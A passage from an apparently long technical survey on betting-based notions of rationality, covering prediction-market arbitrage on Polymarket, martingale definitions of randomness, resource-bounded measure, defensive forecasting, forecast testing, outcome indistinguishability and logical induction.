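An operator can instead match traders' offers with one another, without quoting prices or taking any risk. It is then in the exploiter's position, because it seeks a set of offers that together cannot lose it money. Chen and colleagues report that matching takes polynomial time for bets on a horse's finishing position but is NP-hard for bets that one horse will beat another. For bets on arbitrary combinations of yes-or-no events, matching is coNP-complete if the operator may accept part of an offer, and apparently harder if it must accept each offer whole.

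*Efficiency of Constant Log Utility Market Makers* (2025) extends the #P-hardness of pricing to a wider family of market makers. Pricing is easy in some cases, such as bets on how far a team will get in a knockout tournament. For harder cases, *Arbitrage-Free Combinatorial Market Making via Integer Programming* (2016) describes a market maker that uses local constraints to remove part of the arbitrage (riskless profit from inconsistent prices) quickly. A slower calculation then removes the rest, and the market maker can interrupt it when a new trade arrives.

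### Arbitrage on Polymarket

Traders on Polymarket, a large prediction market, set prices by posting offers to one another, so inconsistent prices can appear. Trades are settled on a blockchain, and the public record lets researchers estimate who profited. In *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest*, Saguillo, Kiffer and Suarez-Tangil (2025) studied 17,218 yes-or-no questions in markets that closed between April 2024 and April 2025. They estimate that traders made about $39.6 million in arbitrage profits.

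Nearly all of it came from very simple books. About $10.6 million came from single questions on which a trader bought "yes" and "no" for less than $1 in total, or sold both for more than $1. Another $29 million came from sets of mutually exclusive outcomes, such as the candidates in an election, whose prices did not add up to $1. Books that combined two separate markets brought in only about $95,000.

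This last figure is weak evidence of how many such books existed. Saguillo and colleagues used a language model to look for logical links between markets, and it often made mistakes. Among the 46,360 pairs of political markets that closed on the day of the 2024 US election, the model marked 1,576 as linked, but only 13 of those passed both an automatic and a manual check. The researchers compared markets only in pairs with the same topic and closing date, so they would have missed a book across three markets, like the one on A, B and C.

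Gebele, Mutzel and Matthes (2026), in *Executable Arbitrage and Market Efficiency in Prediction Markets*, find a much lower total, about $1.12 million over a longer period and $291,424 in the year that Saguillo and colleagues studied. The totals differ partly because Gebele and colleagues leave out Dutch books on single questions, since Polymarket's "yes" and "no" offers are two views of one order book. In a week of data containing over 308 million messages, they found 20 mismatches between the two views, all apparently glitches in the data feed.

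The studies also define a book differently. Saguillo and colleagues group purchases that a trader made within about an hour and let the trader leave out unlikely outcomes. A trader who covers every candidate except one with a 1% chance of winning has an excellent bet but not a sure gain, and one who buys the tickets over an hour risks a change in prices. Gebele and colleagues require either a complete set of tickets bought within ten minutes or a recorded conversion of tickets bought about ten seconds earlier. Their estimate is the better one for Dutch books in the strict sense.

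The conversions matter because they release the trader's money early. In a market with outcomes A, B and C, a ticket on "not A" and a ticket on "not B" together pay $1 if A or B happens and $2 if C does. That equals $1 in cash plus a ticket on C, and Polymarket will swap the two tickets for the cash and the C ticket at any time. It offers no swap in the other direction, so a trader who exploits the opposite mispricing generally has to hold a complete set of tickets until the event is decided. About 97% of the profit that Gebele and colleagues counted came through swaps. In their order-book data from April and May 2026, the kind of mispricing without a swap appeared 2,098 times and the kind with one appeared 36 times. More than half of the mispricings whose duration they studied lasted over 50 minutes.

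Anyone could find these books by adding up prices. They probably survive because the profit is too small to justify tying up money until the event is settled. *Arbitrage Analysis in Polymarket NBA Markets* (2026) examines basketball betting on the same platform and finds that riskless profit is limited mainly by how few tickets are available at the mispriced odds. An exploiter of books this simple runs short of capital and willing counterparties long before it runs short of computing power.

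## Randomness defined by bettors with limited computation

An exploiter can also bet on a long series of outcomes and look for a pattern. Suppose an agent takes bets on every bit (0 or 1) of an endless sequence and always charges $0.50 for a $1 ticket. Whether a bettor can get rich at these prices depends on the sequence and on how much the bettor can compute. Mathematicians call a sequence random relative to a class of bettors if none of them can win an unlimited amount on it at even odds.

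### Betting without debt

A martingale is a rule for betting on a sequence at fair odds, recorded as the bettor's capital after each possible run of outcomes. If w is the string of bits so far, d(w) is the bettor's capital at that point, and w0 and w1 are the same string with a 0 or a 1 added. A martingale is never negative and always satisfies

d(w) = (d(w0) + d(w1)) / 2.

The bettor therefore stands to gain exactly as much on one value of the next bit as it stands to lose on the other. It succeeds on a sequence if its capital eventually passes every bound. (Gamblers use the same word for the system of doubling the stake after each loss.)

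For example, a bettor starts with $1 on the sequence 010101… and stakes half its capital each round that the alternation will continue. Its capital grows by a factor of 1.5 per bit, reaching about $3,325 after 20 rounds. Against a fair coin, the bettor would break even on average. Bienvenu and Shen (2009) explain in *Algorithmic information theory and martingales* that the chance of a martingale turning $1 into $C against a fair coin is at most 1/C. Reaching $3,325 is therefore strong evidence that the bits did not come from a fair coin.

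### What selection rules miss

In 1919, Richard von Mises made the first well-known attempt to define a random sequence. He required the share of 1s to settle at some limit, and at the same limit in every subsequence picked out by a "selection rule", which may depend on earlier bits but not on the bit being considered. "Take every bit that follows a 0" is a selection rule, and it picks out only 1s from 010101…, so that sequence isn't random. Von Mises generalized from the experience of gamblers, whose systems always failed in the long run. According to *Randomness*, he compared his principle to the energy principle in physics.

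Von Mises did not specify which rules he allowed, and he could not allow them all, because for any sequence of 0s and 1s, some rule selects exactly the positions that hold a 1. Abraham Wald showed that the definition works for any countable list of rules. For a finite list of n rules, his construction sorts positions into 2^n groups by which rules would select them, and fills each group with 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on. Each rule selects a combination of whole groups, so half of the bits it selects are 1s in the long run.

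But every group starts with a 0, so the sequence never contains more 1s than 0s. A fair coin has probability zero of behaving like this forever. In the 1930s, Jean Ville proved that for any countable list of selection rules, some sequence passes them all even though its 1s never outnumber its 0s. Bienvenu and Shen point out that his argument is very close to Wald's, though Ville didn't mention the similarity.

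A martingale can beat all these sequences. If the lead of the 0s grows without limit, a bettor can start with $1 and stake $1 on 0 every time. Its capital is always $1 plus the lead, so it never runs out of money and its winnings are unlimited. If the lead instead keeps returning to zero, the next bit after each return must be a 0, and a bettor can stake everything on it and double its capital. The same strategy works if the lead keeps returning to some higher value and eventually never falls below it. A bettor that doesn't know which case it faces can divide its initial capital among strategies for all of them. A weighted sum of martingales is also a martingale, and it succeeds whenever one of its parts does.

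Selection rules miss this pattern because they detect only winnings that grow in proportion to the number of bets. Under von Mises's definition, being ahead by about √N dollars after N bets of $1 does not count as evidence against randomness. Ville argued that unlimited winnings without debt are reason enough to doubt the coin, however slowly they grow. William Feller was unconvinced, and wrote in a review of one of Ville's early papers that Ville had changed the definition "for unfathomable reasons".

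Ville allowed bettors to use any countable set of strategies. Later mathematicians chose the set by what a computer can do. Per Martin-Löf's definition of randomness, from the 1960s, corresponds to bettors whose capital a program can approximate from below, though the program may give no bound on the error. Claus-Peter Schnorr studied bettors whose capital a program can calculate. In 1992, Jack Lutz required the program to do so within a limit on time or memory. *Resource-Bounded Measure* (Lutz, 2011) extends that theory.

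### A sequence that defeats every bettor within a time limit

A time limit t(n) is the number of steps a bettor may take to compute its capital after n bits. For each time limit, there is a sequence on which no bettor within the limit succeeds, and a program with somewhat more time can compute that sequence.

A program can easily build a sequence that defeats one bettor. At each step it calculates what the bettor's capital would be after a 0 and after a 1, and it adds the bit that gives the smaller amount. The bettor's current capital is the average of the two amounts, so the smaller one can't exceed it, and the bettor never has more than it started with.

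With several bettors, a bit that loses money for one may make money for another, so the program tracks a weighted sum of their capital. Suppose each bettor starts with $1 and bettor i has weight 2^−i. The sum is a martingale that starts at no more than $1, and the program can keep it from growing as before. Since no bettor's capital is negative, bettor i can never hold more than 2^i dollars, which is $1,024 for the tenth bettor. *Probabilistic vs deterministic gamblers* (2021) gives the general cap as 1/q for a bettor with weight q.

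The program can't simulate an endless list of bettors at once, and no general test can pick out, from a list of all possible programs, those that always bet fairly and finish on time. *Resource bounded Kučera–Gács Theorems* (Nandakumar, S and Tiwari, 2026) describes a solution by Ambos-Spies, Neis and Terwijn. Program i joins the sum only when the sequence is 2^i bits long, with its capital reset to $1, so only 19 programs have joined when the sequence is a million bits long. If a program overruns the time limit or breaks the fairness rule, the calculation freezes its capital. After joining, program i can multiply its capital by at most 2^i, and its earlier winnings were finite, so it never succeeds.

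Calculating this sum after n bits takes about t(n) × n × log n steps. So if bettors have n³ steps, about n⁵ × log n steps are enough for a program to write out the first n bits of a sequence that defeats them all, and this is still polynomial time.

A sequence that defeats all polynomial-time bettors takes more than polynomial time to compute. If a polynomial-time program could compute it, a bettor could run the same program, stake everything on each bit it predicts, and double its capital every round. The construction works if t(n) grows faster than every polynomial, as n^(log n) does. No single polynomial-time bettor succeeds on every sequence where another succeeds. If one did, a polynomial-time program could build a sequence that defeats it, and a second polynomial-time bettor would win on that sequence by running the program.

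Complexity theorists state these facts in terms of yes-or-no problems. They list all inputs in order and let the nth bit of a sequence be the answer for the nth input. That input is about log₂ n bits long, so a running time polynomial in n is exponential in the input's length. The class E contains the problems that a computer can solve in 2^(cm) steps on inputs of length m, for some constant c. The larger class EXP allows 2^(m^c) steps. For each fixed k, E contains a sequence that defeats every bettor limited to n^k steps. No sequence in E defeats every polynomial-time bettor, because for each sequence some such bettor has time to compute it, but EXP contains sequences that defeat them all.

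Lutz used the same construction to define "most problems in E". He treats a set of problems as negligible within E if a single polynomial-time bettor succeeds on every problem in E that belongs to the set. Ordinary probability can't provide such a definition because E is countable, so a random sequence has probability zero of belonging to it. The definition is useful only if E itself is not negligible. Lutz proves this by showing that a polynomial-time bettor whose capital reaches $1 at some point on every sequence in E must have started with at least $1.

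An agent that charges $0.50 for every bit of one of these sequences is safe from the whole class of bettors without computing anything. This has been proved, unlike the same claim about remote digits of π. A bettor with enough time to compute the bits could turn $1 into $1,048,576 in 20 rounds. Oesterheld and colleagues use this kind of bounded randomness to say when an agent should value a payoff it cannot compute as if it were a lottery. If the bettors can find patterns in a sequence, the agent has to adjust its prices as it goes, for instance by defensive forecasting.

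### Betting in any order

Bettors can differ in betting order as well as speed. A martingale has to take the bits in order, but other bettors may choose which position to bet on next based on the bits they have already seen, provided they never bet on the same position twice. *A Generalization of Resource-Bounded Measure* introduced such bettors to complexity theory as "betting games".

A bettor with limited computation can profit much more if it may choose the order in which it bets on the bits. Suppose a sequence consists of 200-bit blocks, each containing a scrambled version of a random 100-bit string followed by the string itself. The scrambling is one-to-one, easy to carry out and hard to undo. A bettor that must go in order can't unscramble the string, but when only the last bit of the block remains, it can try both values and see which one gives the scrambled version. It can therefore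 double its capital at least once per block. A bettor that may go in any order can look at the string first without staking anything, scramble it, and then double its capital 100 times by betting on the first half of the block.

Both bettors succeed in this example, because the definition requires only unlimited winnings. According to *Polynomial-Time Random Oracles and Separating Complexity Classes* (Hitchcock, Sekoni and Shafei, 2018), it is an open problem whether polynomial-time bettors that choose the order of their bets can succeed on any sequence that defeats all polynomial-time martingales. Even with this freedom, no polynomial-time bettor succeeds on all of EXP. *A Generalization of Resource-Bounded Measure* shows that the two kinds of bettor are equivalent for measure on E and EXP if strong pseudorandom generators exist, as most cryptographers believe.

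The order of the bits would matter more if coin tosses made computers far more powerful. *Closure of resource-bounded randomness notions under polynomial time permutations* (2017) considers the case where polynomial-time programs with access to coin tosses can solve every problem in EXP. Every polynomial-time martingale could then fail on some sequence, yet one could succeed after the sequence's bits were rearranged. That martingale would use the early bits of the rearranged sequence as coin tosses to calculate later ones. Few computer scientists expect coin tosses to be this powerful, but nobody has ruled it out.

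A similar question is open even for bettors with no time limit. Nobody knows whether computable bettors that choose the order of their bets can beat every sequence that fails Martin-Löf's test. One such bettor is not enough, because each one has an endless losing streak on some sequence, but two might be. *Betting strategies with bounded splits* (Petrović, 2023) shows that a pair fails if both bettors skip an ever-growing number of positions, at a rate with a computable lower bound, or if both skip a share of positions that shrinks to zero. Neither result rules out a pair in which, for instance, one bettor skips half of all positions and the other skips only a handful.

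Whether a sequence counts as random also depends on how a bettor's success is defined. Buss, Cenzer and Remmel (2014), in *Sub-Computable Bounded Randomness*, require a bettor to meet a schedule: for each n, it must have at least 2^n times its starting capital by a stated position in the sequence. This makes it much easier for a sequence to count as random. For one large class of programs, Buss and colleagues construct a computable sequence on which no bettor in that class can meet such a schedule, even though the share of 0s does not settle at one half. A bettor without a schedule would win by exploiting that imbalance.

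### Predicting the next bit in cryptography

Cryptographers also define randomness by what an efficient opponent can do. A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali count its output as pseudorandom if it passes every polynomial-time statistical test. Equivalently, no polynomial-time program that has seen the output so far can guess the next bit correctly with probability noticeably above one half.

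A predictor that guesses correctly even 51% of the time can steadily grow its capital by betting a small fixed share of it on each guess. A bettor can also serve as a statistical test, because it has at most a 1% chance of turning $1 into $100 against a fair coin. If it does so on 2% of a generator's seeds, the generator's output can't be pseudorandom.

The secret seed allows a pseudorandom generator to be faster than the opponents it defeats. A generator that runs in n² steps can be secure against opponents that take n^10 steps, or any other polynomial number. A sequence with no secret in it can't have this property. But the generator's security depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute and hard to invert. The weighted-sum construction needs no such assumption. It also gives a single infinite sequence, whereas a generator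 defeats its opponents for most seeds and on outputs of limited length.

### Bettors that can count

*Counting Martingales for Measure and Dimension in Complexity Classes* (Hitchcock, Sekoni and Shafei, 2025) studies bettors that are more powerful than polynomial-time ones but no more powerful than those with a polynomial amount of memory. In the basic version, the bettor's capital is the number of solutions to some problem in NP, divided by a power of 2.

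Such a bettor can beat a pseudorandom generator. Before each bit, it counts the seeds whose output begins with the bits so far and divides its capital between 0 and 1 in proportion to how many of those seeds give each as the next bit. If the generator stretches 100-bit seeds to 1,000 bits, the bettor multiplies its capital by at least 2^900. A polynomial-time bettor can't do this for long seeds, because it has no known way to count the matching ones. Hitchcock and colleagues prove that if one-way functions exist, counting bettors can achieve faster growth on some sets of sequences than any polynomial-time bettor can.

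Counting also helps a bettor succeed on problems that a computer can solve using coin tosses. If a program gives the right answer for three quarters of the possible coin-toss outcomes, a bettor that can count the outcomes leading to each answer will multiply its capital by 1.5 on each bit, as in the example of 010101…. Repeating the program makes errors rarer and brings the factor close to 2. Hitchcock and colleagues use this to show that a single counting bettor can succeed on all problems that such programs solve in polynomial time. It is unknown whether a polynomial-time bettor can do the same, and an answer would also settle whether polynomial-time programs with coin tosses can solve every problem in EXP. They extend their result to problems that a quantum computer can solve in polynomial time, using a variant that subtracts one count from another.

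The construction that defeats other bettors also defeats counting bettors, but the program that builds the sequence has to determine their capital. Hitchcock and colleagues allow the program exponential time and the ability to look up exact counts. For the basic version, they show that approximate counts are enough, which reduces the computing power needed to defeat the bettor.

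## Calibration defined by bettors with limited computation

A weather forecaster who announces a 30% chance of rain is in effect selling, for $0.30, a ticket that pays $1 if it rains. Unlike an agent that charges $0.50 for every bit, the forecaster can change the price each day. The forecasts are calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for other probabilities.

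Calibration can also be defined in terms of betting. Suppose it rains on 40% of the days with a 30% forecast. A bettor who pays $0.30 on each of those days for a ticket that returns $1 if it rains makes an average of $0.10 per ticket. If the forecasts are calibrated, a bettor who chooses bets by price alone cannot profit on average.

This is a weak requirement, as Foster and Hart (2023) illustrate with a place where it rains every second day. One forecaster always says 50%, and another says 100% on wet days and 0% on dry days. Both are perfectly calibrated. But a bettor who can tell odd days from even ones can trade tickets that pay $1 if it rains with the first forecaster, buying one for $0.50 on each wet day and selling one for $0.50 on each dry day, for a sure profit of $0.50 a day. The second forecaster loses nothing. So calibration depends on which rules bettors may use to choose their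 days, and each class of bettors defines its own version.

Vovk, Takemura and Shafer (2018), in *Defensive Forecasting*, a paper that first appeared in 2005, show how a limit on a bettor's winnings becomes a limit on the forecaster's errors. A bettor starts with $1 and, whenever the forecast is 30%, buys ε tickets for each dollar of capital. If its capital is at most C dollars after N such days, the share of those days with rain can exceed 30% by at most

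ln C / (εN) + ε.

With ε = 0.02, C = 100 and N = 10,000, the limit is 4.3 percentage points. A second bettor who sells instead of buying gives the same limit in the other direction. A forecaster who keeps both bettors from getting rich must therefore be roughly calibrated at 30%.

### Defeating a bettor whose strategy the forecaster knows

Vovk and colleagues prove that a forecaster can keep such bettors from gaining anything, whatever the weather. Before the forecaster names a price, the bettor has to announce S(p), the number of tickets it will buy at each price p, with negative numbers for sales. The bettor gains S(p)(y − p), where y is 1 if it rains and 0 if it doesn't.

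Suppose S(p) varies continuously with p. If it is zero at some price, the forecaster announces that price and the bettor trades nothing. If it is never zero, it must be positive everywhere or negative everywhere, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero. The forecaster then announces $1 if the bettor buys at every price, or $0 if the bettor sells at every price. The bettor can't profit in any of these cases. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) credits Levin with having essentially the same idea earlier, and *Predictions as statements and decisions* gives Akimichi Takemura's extension to more than two outcomes.

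The method also works against many bettors at once. The forecaster gives each bettor a weight, adds up their weighted stakes, and looks for a price at which the total is zero. The weighted sum of their capital then never grows. If none of them can go into debt, this limits what each can win, as it did for martingales. If each narrow range of prices has bettors who concentrate on it, the forecaster becomes approximately calibrated over the whole range.

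The forecaster can find the right price by repeatedly halving an interval, and twenty halvings locate it to within a millionth. At each trial price it must compute every bettor's response, so its total computing time is roughly the bettors' combined time multiplied by the number of trials. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025), a tutorial on these methods, represents the bettors as a list of d tests. Each test gives every day a weight between −1 and 1, which may depend on the forecast. After T days, the weighted average of the forecaster's errors is at most √(d/T) on every test. For 100 tests and a million days, the limit is 0.01.

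The resulting forecasts can look sensible. Vovk and colleagues tried a version that looks for a price at which its past errors at similar prices cancel out. On 1,000 simulated coin tosses, it gave almost the same forecasts as a standard rule based on the share of ones so far. When they followed the tosses with 1,000 zeros, its forecasts fell fairly quickly. When they then added 1,000 ones, the forecasts rose again but paused around 50%.

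But with too few bettors, the forecasts can be badly wrong. Perdomo and Recht show that if a forecaster only needs its average forecast to match the overall frequency of rain, it can announce 100% after every wet day and 0% after every dry one. Over T days, its average is off by at most 1/T. If it rains every second day, this forecaster is wrong every day, and a bettor who knows the pattern makes $1 a day.

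The forecaster has an advantage in these games because it sees the bettor's strategy before naming a price. A bettor who sees the prices first and can choose the questions can do much better. MacFie (2017), in *Plausibility and probability in deductive reasoning*, applies a theorem of Gutfreund, Shaltiel and Ta-Shma to an agent that prices satisfiability questions. If some problems in NP have no polynomial-time solution, then for any polynomial-time method of setting prices, a polynomial-time buyer can gain more than some fixed amount at infinitely many question lengths.

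### Why the stakes have to be continuous

The statistician Philip Dawid described weather that defeats any forecaster who does not randomize. It rains exactly when the forecast is below 50%. Suppose a ticket pays $1 if it rains, and the forecast sets its price. A bettor who buys one ticket at any price below $0.50 and sells one at any other price makes at least $0.50 a day. The forecaster can't prevent this, because the bettor's stake jumps from 1 ticket to −1 at $0.50 without passing through zero.

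If the stake must vary continuously with the price, the bettor has to switch gradually from buying to selling, for instance as the price rises from $0.49 to $0.51. The forecaster can then announce a price near $0.50 at which the bettor trades nothing. The forecasts are still badly calibrated, since it rains on every day with a forecast just under 50%, but Vovk and colleagues point out that nobody who reads the forecasts to limited precision can detect this. The traders in logical induction work under a similar continuity restriction.

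A forecaster who randomizes can be calibrated even by the sharper standard. Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that such a forecaster can bring its forecasts as close as it likes to the observed frequencies on any sequence of weather fixed in advance. The forecaster needs very little randomness. In a method that Perdomo and Recht describe, it calculates a defensive forecast and rounds it at random to a neighbouring point on a grid, keeping the average unchanged. With a grid of tenths, it would round 49% to 50% nine times in ten and to 40% otherwise. The weather must not respond to the result of the rounding. With a suitable grid, the total error at each announced probability over T days grows roughly as T^(2/3). Ignoring constant factors, the error averaged over a million days is about 1%.

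### Passing a test without knowing anything about the weather

None of these forecasters knows any meteorology, so a good calibration record does not prove expertise. This is a problem for anyone who wants to choose a forecaster on that basis.

Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that the problem extends well beyond calibration tests. Suppose a test gives a verdict after a finite number of days and passes, with probability at least 1 − ε, any forecaster who announces the true probabilities, whatever they are. Then an ignorant forecaster has a randomized strategy that passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every possible sequence of weather. A forecaster who knew the probability distribution generating the weather could announce the true probabilities and pass with that probability, so by the minimax theorem some single randomized strategy does at least as well against every sequence. But n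 days have 2^n possible sequences, and Sandroni's theorem puts no limit on the computation needed to find or follow the strategy.

Fortnow and Vohra (2009), in *The Complexity of Forecast Testing*, show that this computation can be infeasible. Their test treats the record of wet and dry days as bits that encode a number m, followed by a list of primes. The forecaster fails if the list is the factorization of m and the probability it gave to the list's bits, given the bits for m, is below ε. Otherwise, the forecaster passes.

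A forecaster who announces the true probabilities fails this test with probability less than ε, because it fails only when an event with probability below ε given m occurs. An ignorant forecaster must pass on every sequence, including, for every m, the one that spells out m and its factors, so it must give the correct factors a probability of at least ε. Anyone with the forecaster's program could then feed it m, sample the remaining bits from its forecasts, and expect to find the factors within about 1/ε attempts.

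So if no polynomial-time program, even a randomized one, can factor every number, no polynomial-time forecaster can pass this test with high probability on every sequence. The test can run in linear time (a number of steps proportional to the length of the record). Fortnow and Vohra prove this for forecasters who don't randomize and say that the proof extends to those who do. A simple procedure can generate the weather by choosing two large primes at random and outputting their product and then the primes, much like the exploiter with the two 300-digit primes. A forecaster who passes on weather like this could break many current cryptosystems.

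They also describe a linear-time test that an ignorant forecaster can pass only if it can solve PSPACE-hard problems. A third result, which needs no unproved assumption, is that for any time limit on forecasters, some test defeats every forecaster within that limit, though the test may take longer than the forecasters by a polynomial factor.

Hu and Shmaya (2013), in *Expressible inspections*, remove the time limit on the forecaster. They construct a test that runs in linear time and that no computable strategy can pass without knowing the true probabilities. The test may reject a forecaster on any day, however late. It passes forecasters who know the true probabilities, provided these are rational numbers. But for any test that a computer can carry out, some ignorant forecaster can pass it if that forecaster can also look up whether any given program will ever stop, which no computer can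 determine in general.

Fortnow and Vohra go too far in concluding that Sandroni's theorem probably has little relevance to testing practical forecasters. The tests people use are calibration tests, and Hu and Shmaya note that polynomial-time strategies can pass the calibration tests in the literature without any knowledge. The factoring test exposes an ignorant forecaster only if the sequence of weather outcomes happens to encode a factorization.

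### Forecasts that a limited observer cannot tell from the truth

Other tests check forecasts for errors that a bounded observer could notice. Suppose a hospital gives every patient a 70% chance of surviving for five years. Half the patients are young, and 90% of them survive, while only 50% of the older patients do. The forecasts are calibrated overall, but a bettor who knows the patients' ages can make an average of $0.20 per ticket by buying tickets on the young and selling them on the old. Multicalibration rules this out by requiring calibration within every group on a list, such as all groups that a program of a given size can pick out. A weaker condition, multi-accuracy, requires only that the average prediction in each group match the average outcome.

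*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) restates these conditions in cryptographic terms. A distinguisher is a program that receives a patient's file and an outcome, and outputs 1 or 0. The outcome is either the actual one or the result of a coin toss with the predicted probability. The predictions are outcome indistinguishable if, for every distinguisher in a class, the probability of outputting 1 differs by at most ε between the two cases.

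A little algebra turns a distinguisher into a bettor. Let A(1) and A(0) be its answers for a patient who survives and for the same patient if they die, let p be the predicted probability of survival, and let y be the real outcome. The difference between its two chances of answering 1 equals the average of

(A(1) − A(0)) × (y − p).

This is the average profit of a bettor who buys A(1) − A(0) tickets on each patient at the predicted price. Outcome indistinguishability therefore means that no bettor in the class, trading at most one ticket per patient, makes an average profit of more than ε.

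Dwork and colleagues define four levels, depending on what the distinguisher can see. The first is closely equivalent to multi-accuracy and the second to multicalibration. In the table, s is the size of the distinguishers, measured as the number of elementary operations in a circuit, d is the number of bits that describe a patient, and c is a constant that may differ between rows. The last row is for distinguishers of polynomial size.

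| What the distinguisher sees | Size of predictor that is enough |
|---|---|
| The patient's file and an outcome | c × s/ε² |
| Also the prediction for that patient | c × s/ε² |
| Also predictions for q patients of its choice | s × q^(c/ε²) |
| The predictor's full program | d^(2^(c/ε²)) |

None of these sizes depends on how complicated the true probabilities are, because the predictor can be built by correcting one mistake at a time. Whenever some distinguisher has an edge of more than ε, the designer moves each prediction by ε in the direction of the corresponding bet. This lowers the average squared distance between the predictions and the true probabilities by at least ε². That distance starts at no more than 1, so the designer needs at most 1/ε² corrections, or 100 if ε is 0.1.

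At the first two levels, each correction adds about one distinguisher to the predictor. At the third, the distinguisher queries q other predictions, so each correction also adds q copies of the current predictor. With q = 10 and 100 corrections, the predictor's size could grow by a factor of 10^100.

Dwork and colleagues also give evidence that some of this computation is unavoidable. They assume that the time needed to count the groups of k people who all know one another, in a network of d people, grows at least as fast as d^(αk) for some fixed α above zero. Then, for ε = 1/(100k), there are distinguishers that take only about d³ steps but defeat every predictor that takes much less than d^(αk) steps. These distinguishers check the predictor's answers to counting questions against its answers to slightly easier ones. A bettor who can ask an agent for prices on any question can similarly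 use the agent's own computation to exploit it.

The counting problems are artificial, but Dwork and colleagues use them to argue that auditors of risk-prediction programs, such as those that courts use, should at least be able to run the program on cases they choose. Such an auditor may be able to run much stronger tests than one with the same computing power who sees only past predictions.

Dwork and colleagues assume that patients are drawn from a fixed population. Perdomo and Recht show that defensive forecasting gives a similar guarantee for sequences that may follow no stable pattern, such as daily weather. Under a family of tests, the finished record looks almost as if each day's weather had been a coin toss with the announced probability, and the average discrepancy over T days shrinks in proportion to 1/√T.

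Predictions can pass all these tests and still be far from the truth. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, every outcome is certain in advance, half of them one way and half the other, but no efficient program can tell which are which. If a predictor gives everyone a 50% chance, no efficient observer can distinguish its predictions from the truth.

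## Logical induction: prices that no polynomial-time trader can exploit

Someone who prices mathematical sentences, unlike a weather forecaster who finds out every evening whether it rained, may wait years for an answer or never get one, because some sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof. The sentences are also logically connected, so a proof of one can change what tickets on the others are worth. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016, extends the betting approach to this setting. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) describes it as a weak "no Dutch book" condition, under which an efficient bookmaker can't make unlimited money from the agent without taking unlimited risks.

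### Sentences, proofs and plausible worlds

The agent works in a formal language, such as the language of Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Each day it posts a price for a $1 ticket on every sentence in the language, and it must buy or sell at those prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call the infinite sequence of daily price lists a market and require that a program can compute it.

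Proofs come from a separate deductive process, which outputs a finite list of sentences each day and never removes any. In the usual example, the list for day n contains every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The agent can read the list, but the goal is to set good prices before the proofs appear.

In this theory, a world assigns "true" or "false" to every sentence. It is plausible on day n if it makes everything on that day's list true and obeys the rules for "and", "or" and "not". These are the only conditions, so a world in which the 87,653rd digit of π is a 3 stays plausible until the list contains enough to refute it, whatever the digit really is. As the list grows, the set of plausible worlds shrinks, and in the long run only worlds consistent with the axioms remain.

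### Traders and exploitation

A trader is a program that takes the day number as input and outputs an order. For each sentence it trades, the order contains a formula that calculates how many tickets to buy or sell from the prices up to and including today's. This amount must vary continuously with the prices, which ensures that the agent can always find suitable prices to post. For example, a trader might compare A with "not not A", buy the cheaper one and sell the other, in an amount equal to the price difference. If the prices are $0.50 and $0.53, it trades 0.03 of a ticket each way and makes about a tenth of a cent, without any information about what A means.

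To find a trader's net worth on day n in a plausible world W, add up the result of every trade so far:

Σ xᵢ(A) × (W(A) − Pᵢ(A)), over all days i ≤ n and all sentences A.

Here xᵢ(A) is the number of tickets on A that the trader bought on day i (negative if it sold), Pᵢ(A) is the price that day, and W(A) is 1 if A is true in W and 0 if it is false. The trader exploits the market if these sums, taken over every day and every world plausible on that day, have a lower bound but no upper bound. This means that the trader never risks losing more than some fixed amount, perhaps $1, and that for any amount, however large, its net worth exceeds that amount on some day in some plausible world.

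A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. An agent whose prices meet this criterion is a logical inductor. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a program can compute such prices for any deductive process, though their algorithm is far too slow for practical use.

A trader can exploit a market even if none of its tickets ever pays out. Suppose the axioms prove "A or B" but neither A nor B alone, so tickets on A and B will never pay out. A trader buys ten tickets on A at $0.20 and ten on B at $0.30, for $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the tickets are worth at least $10. If the agent keeps offering these prices, the trader can keep buying and its net worth will grow without limit.

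### How the criterion departs from the classical Dutch book

By the classical standard, a buyer who pays $0.50 for a ticket on an unproved theorem has a sure gain of $0.50. In logical induction, the same ticket counts as a gain of $0.50 in some plausible worlds and a loss of $0.50 in others until the proof appears, even if the buyer has privately proved the theorem. A program can also calculate a trader's worst plausible position on any given day, because the list is finite and truth tables show which combinations of "true" and "false" fit it. No program can do this in general for the logically possible worlds.

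A classical exploiter also wins by making any sure profit, while a trader has to make an unlimited one. An agent that starts out ignorant can't avoid all losses, since a fast program may contain a million theorems that the agent has not yet encountered. Because the criterion tolerates every finite loss, changing the prices on finitely many days never affects whether a market meets it, as Garrabrant and colleagues prove. An agent could set every price to $0 on day 23, sell tickets on "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing, and still be a logical inductor.

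Some limit on the traders' computing time is unavoidable. The time hierarchy theorem implies that every computable agent keeps mispricing some questions that a program with more running time can answer, so no such agent is safe from all computable traders.

Polynomial time is a convenient limit on the traders' computation. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017) say in their shorter account, *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, that this particular limit is not crucial to the definition. They credit the idea of weakening the Dutch book test to Hacking and the philosopher Ellery Eells.

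### Why prices settle down

The simplest consequence of the criterion is that the price of every sentence converges. Suppose that the price of A keeps swinging between $0.40 and $0.60 forever. A trader can buy one ticket whenever the price is low and it has none, and sell the ticket when the price is high. Its accounts for the first three cycles look like this:

| Trade | Cash | Net worth if A is false | Net worth if A is true |
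|---|---|---|---|
| Buys at $0.40 | −$0.40 | −$0.40 | $0.60 |
| Sells at $0.60 | $0.20 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Buys at $0.40 | −$0.20 | −$0.20 | $0.80 |
| Sells at $0.60 | $0.40 | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Buys at $0.40 | $0.00 | $0.00 | $1.00 |
| Sells at $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.60 | $0.60 |

The trader is never more than $0.40 down, and after k cycles it is $0.20 × k ahead in every plausible world. It therefore exploits the market, so a logical inductor's prices can't swing like this forever.

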